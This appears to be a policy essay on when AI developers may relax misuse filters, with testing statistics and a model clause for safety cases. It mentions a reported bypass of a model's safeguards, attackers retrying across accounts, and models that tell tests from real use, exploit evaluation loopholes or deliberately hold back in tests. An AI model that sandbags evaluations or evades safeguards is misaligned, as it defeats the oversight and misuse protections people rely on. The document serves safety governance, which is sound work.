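A developer might give any of five reasons for relaxing an AI safety level. Better tests may show that the model is less capable than people feared, or a cheaper safeguard may do the same job. Defences outside the company may have improved, equally capable models may be freely available, or the developer may have retired the model.

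### How AI models differ from terrorist threats

A long period without incidents is weaker evidence that a model is safe than that a terrorist threat has passed, because the model keeps its abilities. There may have been no incidents only because the filter works or because nobody dangerous has tried yet.

The earlier equation for a changing danger shows how much this matters. For a fixed model, $b$, the rate at which high danger ends by itself, is zero. But $a$, the rate at which a harmless model becomes dangerous, is above zero, because people keep finding prompts, tools and training methods that draw more out of the same model. If $q_0$ is the probability that the model is dangerous today and nobody tests it, the probability after $t$ years is

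$$q(t) = 1 - (1 - q_0)e^{-at}$$

If the probability starts at 20% and $a$ is 10% a year, it reaches 35% after two years. A developer with no new evidence should therefore become more worried over time.

Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Scientists at Pinatubo didn't face this problem, because although their readings could mislead them, monitoring the volcano didn't change its behavior.

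Finally, some decisions about models are irreversible. A government that lowers its threat level too early can raise it again the same day, and a developer can restore a filter just as quickly on a model it hosts. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies or make sure they all receive safety updates, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. Publishing weights should therefore never count as one stage of a gradual relaxation.

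Developers have a large advantage over terrorism agencies because they can experiment. They can switch off a filter in a closed setting and pay people to attack the model hundreds of times.

### Better tests show less ability

This ground most clearly applies to a safeguard that a developer added as a precaution. The most convincing evidence would come from novices attempting real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet for five laboratory tasks, which together modelled a genetic engineering workflow. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. If the group with the model did no better in such a trial, and the trial was large enough to rule out a dangerous amount of help, the developer would have a good reason to relax the safeguard.

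New tests can also show that an alarm was false. Karnofsky notes that a model may appear to have a dangerous ability because it memorised similar problems during training. Testing it on new problems would show whether it can do more than repeat memorised answers.

However, a poor result may reflect the people using the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than with the novices. A trial that measures only novices' performance can therefore miss abilities that a more skilled user could elicit.

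To use this ground, a developer needs results from the model working alone and from experts trying to get the most out of it, as well as from novices. Karnofsky accepts that probably nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. The rule should therefore require the developer to show an upper limit on the risk rather than prove that there is none.

### A cheaper safeguard does the same job

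The main drawback of the old Fable 5 filter was that it blocked legitimate work. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful questions and sensitive research. The announcement gives the reduction in handovers but not how many harmful requests get past either version, so outsiders can't judge whether the new filter misses more of them.

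The best evidence would come from running the same attacks against both safeguards. A reliable comparison takes many attempts. Suppose the old filter let through one attack in 1,000 and the new one lets through five. If the developer ran 300 attacks on the new filter, there would be a 22% chance that none succeeded, and the developer could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

Even a large test may cover only known attacks. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 began with an attack that got past the safeguards. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to discover software vulnerabilities. When the restrictions ended, Fable 5 became widely available, but only selected American organisations with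 government approval regained access to Mythos 5.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the technique Amazon's researchers had found "in over 99% of cases". This helps to explain why the models returned, although the government's own test remains unknown. The 99% figure covers only that technique. If the classifier missed exactly 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

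### Outside defences have improved

An attacker needs more than advice. Karnofsky observes that strict controls on key materials and DNA synthesis could make biological weapons infeasible to produce even with expert help. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general approach of reducing the harm that follows once an ability has spread to a given extent.

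There may be little time to do this. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that once one developer reaches a certain level of ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare. For biology, her tentative suggestions include screening DNA orders, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts downloadable models 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones, which is very little time to rebuild a public health system.

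A developer relying on this ground should test the defences themselves, since budgets and new laws don't show whether the defences work. For example, it could arrange disguised orders to DNA suppliers, with the authorities' agreement. A high average refusal rate may not be enough. If 95 of 100 suppliers refuse a dangerous order, an attacker who tries ten at random has a 42% chance of finding one that accepts.

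The developer also doesn't control these defences. A government could cut their funding a year after the developer removes the filter. Any relaxation on this ground should therefore name the defences it depends on and end if those defences end. Toner doesn't recommend dropping safeguards early either. She wants to lengthen the buffer where possible and values the present delay before equivalent models become openly available. She also admits that the buffer may be too short, or that new techniques may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

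### Equally capable models are freely available

When a buffer runs out, a filter may stop protecting anyone. If every attacker can download an equally capable model with no filter, a hosted model that refuses a medical student's request deprives the student of help without making anyone safer. This is a good argument for judging safeguards by marginal risk, since a rule that ignored the alternatives available to attackers could keep a useless filter in place forever. The *International AI Safety Report* recorded a broad consensus for judging the openness of models in this way. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, likewise describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools.

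But a filter can still be useful when other models are equally capable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, identify conditions under which lowering one company's safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 70% of likely attackers know about a downloadable model and 80% of those can run it. Then 56% can already get help from it, and dropping the filter on a popular hosted model could give the other 44% similar help.

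The argument works even less well for other risks. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, regardless of what rival models do. If one model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk. A developer should therefore use this argument only for misuse, and only where it can test the rival model. Anyone can examine a downloadable model, but a rival's hosted model may have safeguards that outsiders can't see, and the rival could strengthen them at any time.

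The problem is more serious when every developer reasons this way. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total increase of about 10%. If they did this every month, the risk would more than triple in a year, even though each company's increases were small.

A commenter on the essay objected that the risks from different developers overlap. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and whichever builds one first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is then 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points. The essay's author conceded that dividing the total risk by the number of developers had been too simple.

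But the commenter's figures also show how marginal risk can mislead. Each of the three developers can truthfully say it adds only 2.88 points. Together, those contributions come to 8.64 points, leaving more than 80 points that no developer accounts for. If each developer proceeds because its own share is small, the group accepts a total risk that none of them would defend.

Competition could speed this up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The result may not apply to companies, but those that compare their safeguards with a rival's are often worried about losing to it. Comparisons can also raise standards. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to make a significant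 effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost.

Whether developers' standards fall together depends largely on whether they measure added risk against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or one that moves as more dangerous models appear. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that measuring each new model against existing ones could let the total risk grow exponentially. A developer should therefore report risk against both baselines and limit the total risk that its relaxations may add from a fixed date onward.

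### The model is retired

A filter serves no purpose once nobody can send requests to the model. To establish this, a developer needs to show that customers, employees and partners have all lost access, including through older products built on the model.

However, a retired model can still be stolen. Its stored weights keep their abilities, and a thief several years from now may have better techniques for using them. Karnofsky's example commitment covers storage for this reason. A developer that can't secure a dangerous model shouldn't even keep it. The developer should keep the weights secure until it has deleted every copy, and should restore the filter if anyone brings the model back into service. Retiring a downloadable model changes very little, because users still have their copies.

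### A model clause for a misuse filter

Evidence for any of these grounds belongs in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes such a case, which assesses one system, from a framework that covers a whole company. The case needs regular updates, because a claim that no known technique defeats the filter becomes false once somebody finds one. Each claim should therefore be dated and list the events that would invalidate it. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 deployment safeguards already had a section on assessing them continually.

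The clause below is the author's illustration, and no developer has adopted it. It covers a filter that blocks help with biological weapons on a model the developer hosts. Its numbers are starting points for argument.

1. Grounds. The developer may narrow or remove the filter if an up-to-date safety case shows that the model can't give significant help without it, that another safeguard works at least as well, that named outside defences stop the attacks in question, or that a downloadable model already gives the same help. Since a fixed date, all relaxations based on downloadable models may together expose no more than 5% of likely attackers to help they couldn't otherwise get. The developer may switch off the filter when it retires the model but must protect the weights until it has deleted every copy.
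2. Regular review. Every six months, the developer must check whether any of these grounds applies and publish its answer.
3. Tests. Outside teams must attack the system as it would operate after the change. The 95% upper limit on their success rate must be no more than 1% per attempt, after allowing for shared methods and for a model that holds back. If the case depends on outside defences, the teams must try to get past those too. If it depends on a downloadable model, they must instead give both models the same tasks, and the hosted model must do no better.
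4. Waiting time. The developer must publish its results 60 days before the first change and offer a reward to anyone who refutes them.
5. Stages. The change applies to 1% of accounts for 30 days, then 10% for 30 days, then everyone. Logging must continue whether or not the filter blocks anything.
6. Outside sign-off. A reviewer with no financial interest in the developer must see all the results. Before each stage, the reviewer must approve it within 30 days or state what evidence is missing.
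7. Publication. The published results must include the ground for the change, the number of attacks and successes, the harmless requests the filter blocks, and the risk against both baselines. The developer may withhold details that would help attackers.
8. Reinstatement. The developer must restore the filter within 24 hours if it receives a credible report of a successful attack, if logging fails, if a new technique clearly improves the model's dangerous abilities, or if a defence or alternative model named in the safety case is no longer available. It then has 14 days to confirm or dismiss the report. The relaxation also ends after six months unless new tests still meet the limit.

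Like the shelving of an alarm, the relaxation expires on a set date and the protection returns, because a model becomes more worrying the longer it goes untested. Developers might let every relaxation lapse if repeating the tests were too expensive. The reviewer could reduce that cost by accepting earlier results where neither the model nor the known attacks have changed.

### How many tests are enough

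If a team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence comes from

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

Real attempts are rarely independent, because members of a team share ideas. If each team makes $m$ attempts and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of attempts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The result is weaker still if the model deliberately fails a randomly chosen share $h$ of the tests, in which case the limit must be divided by $1-h$.

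| 300 attempts, no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 1.0% |
| 30 teams of ten attempts, correlation 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 30 teams of ten attempts, each team repeating one idea | 9.5% |
| All attempts independent, model holds back in half | 2.0% |
| 30 teams, correlation 0.2, model holds back in half | 5.5% |
| Model holds back in every test | No limit |

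More attempts by the same people soon stop helping. If attempts by the same team have a correlation of 0.2, 30 teams could not bring the limit below about 2%, however many attempts they made. Reaching 1% would take 84 teams making ten attempts each, or 105 teams if the model also held back in a fifth of the tests.

Estimating how often a model holds back is harder. Testers could disguise harmless problems it can solve as dangerous ones and see whether its score drops. But a model might hold back only on problems that really are dangerous, so a steady score would not rule out holding back. Testers should also retrain a copy of the model to score as high as it can and check whether its results improve.

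A developer could also pass by repeating the test until one round happened to record no successes. If the true success rate were 1%, a single round of 300 independent attempts would have only a 5% chance of recording none, but the chance that at least one of ten rounds would record none is 40%. The reviewer should therefore count the attempts from every round on the same system. After one success, the developer would need about 475 independent attempts in total to meet the 1% limit.

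Even a 1% limit on each attempt's chance of success protects people only if attackers can't keep trying. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after any given failed attack half the time, each account gives an attacker at most about a 2% chance, and reaching 63% takes about 50 accounts. Identity checks that stop attackers from opening new accounts therefore matter as much as the filter.

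### What the stages and the logs add

Suppose the full change would allow a million more conversations a month, and one in 10,000 would give real help to someone dangerous. Releasing it to everyone at once would produce about 100 harmful conversations in the first month, compared with about one in the 1% stage and ten in the 10% stage. If reviewers recognise 30% of harmful conversations in the logs, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one in the first stage and a 95% chance in the second. The stages would prevent most of the harm, but about 11 harmful conversations could still happen before the change reached everyone, so a staged release can't replace careful tests beforehand.

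These conditions can't work without logs. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access without the filters. Anthropic later had another model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

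That low number doesn't show that the filters were unnecessary, because the contractors were mostly people doing paid work, not a sample of likely attackers, and the search could have missed cases. The clause would have required Anthropic to restore the filters within 24 hours because the logs were missing. But a setting that nobody knows about can't trigger the clause, so the developer should also send daily test requests to check that the filter and the logs respond.

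The reviewer should decide what counts as a successful attack before an incident happens. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. After such a case, the filter need not be restored if monitoring caught the users before they got significant help. If they had already received it, the filter should be restored while investigators find out how.

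The clause makes outside review compulsory because an optional review may never happen. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed Anthropic's decision to cover both total and marginal risk in its August report, but noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review. The clause also gives the reviewer a deadline, since a reviewer who never answered could keep a filter in place as effectively as one who refused.
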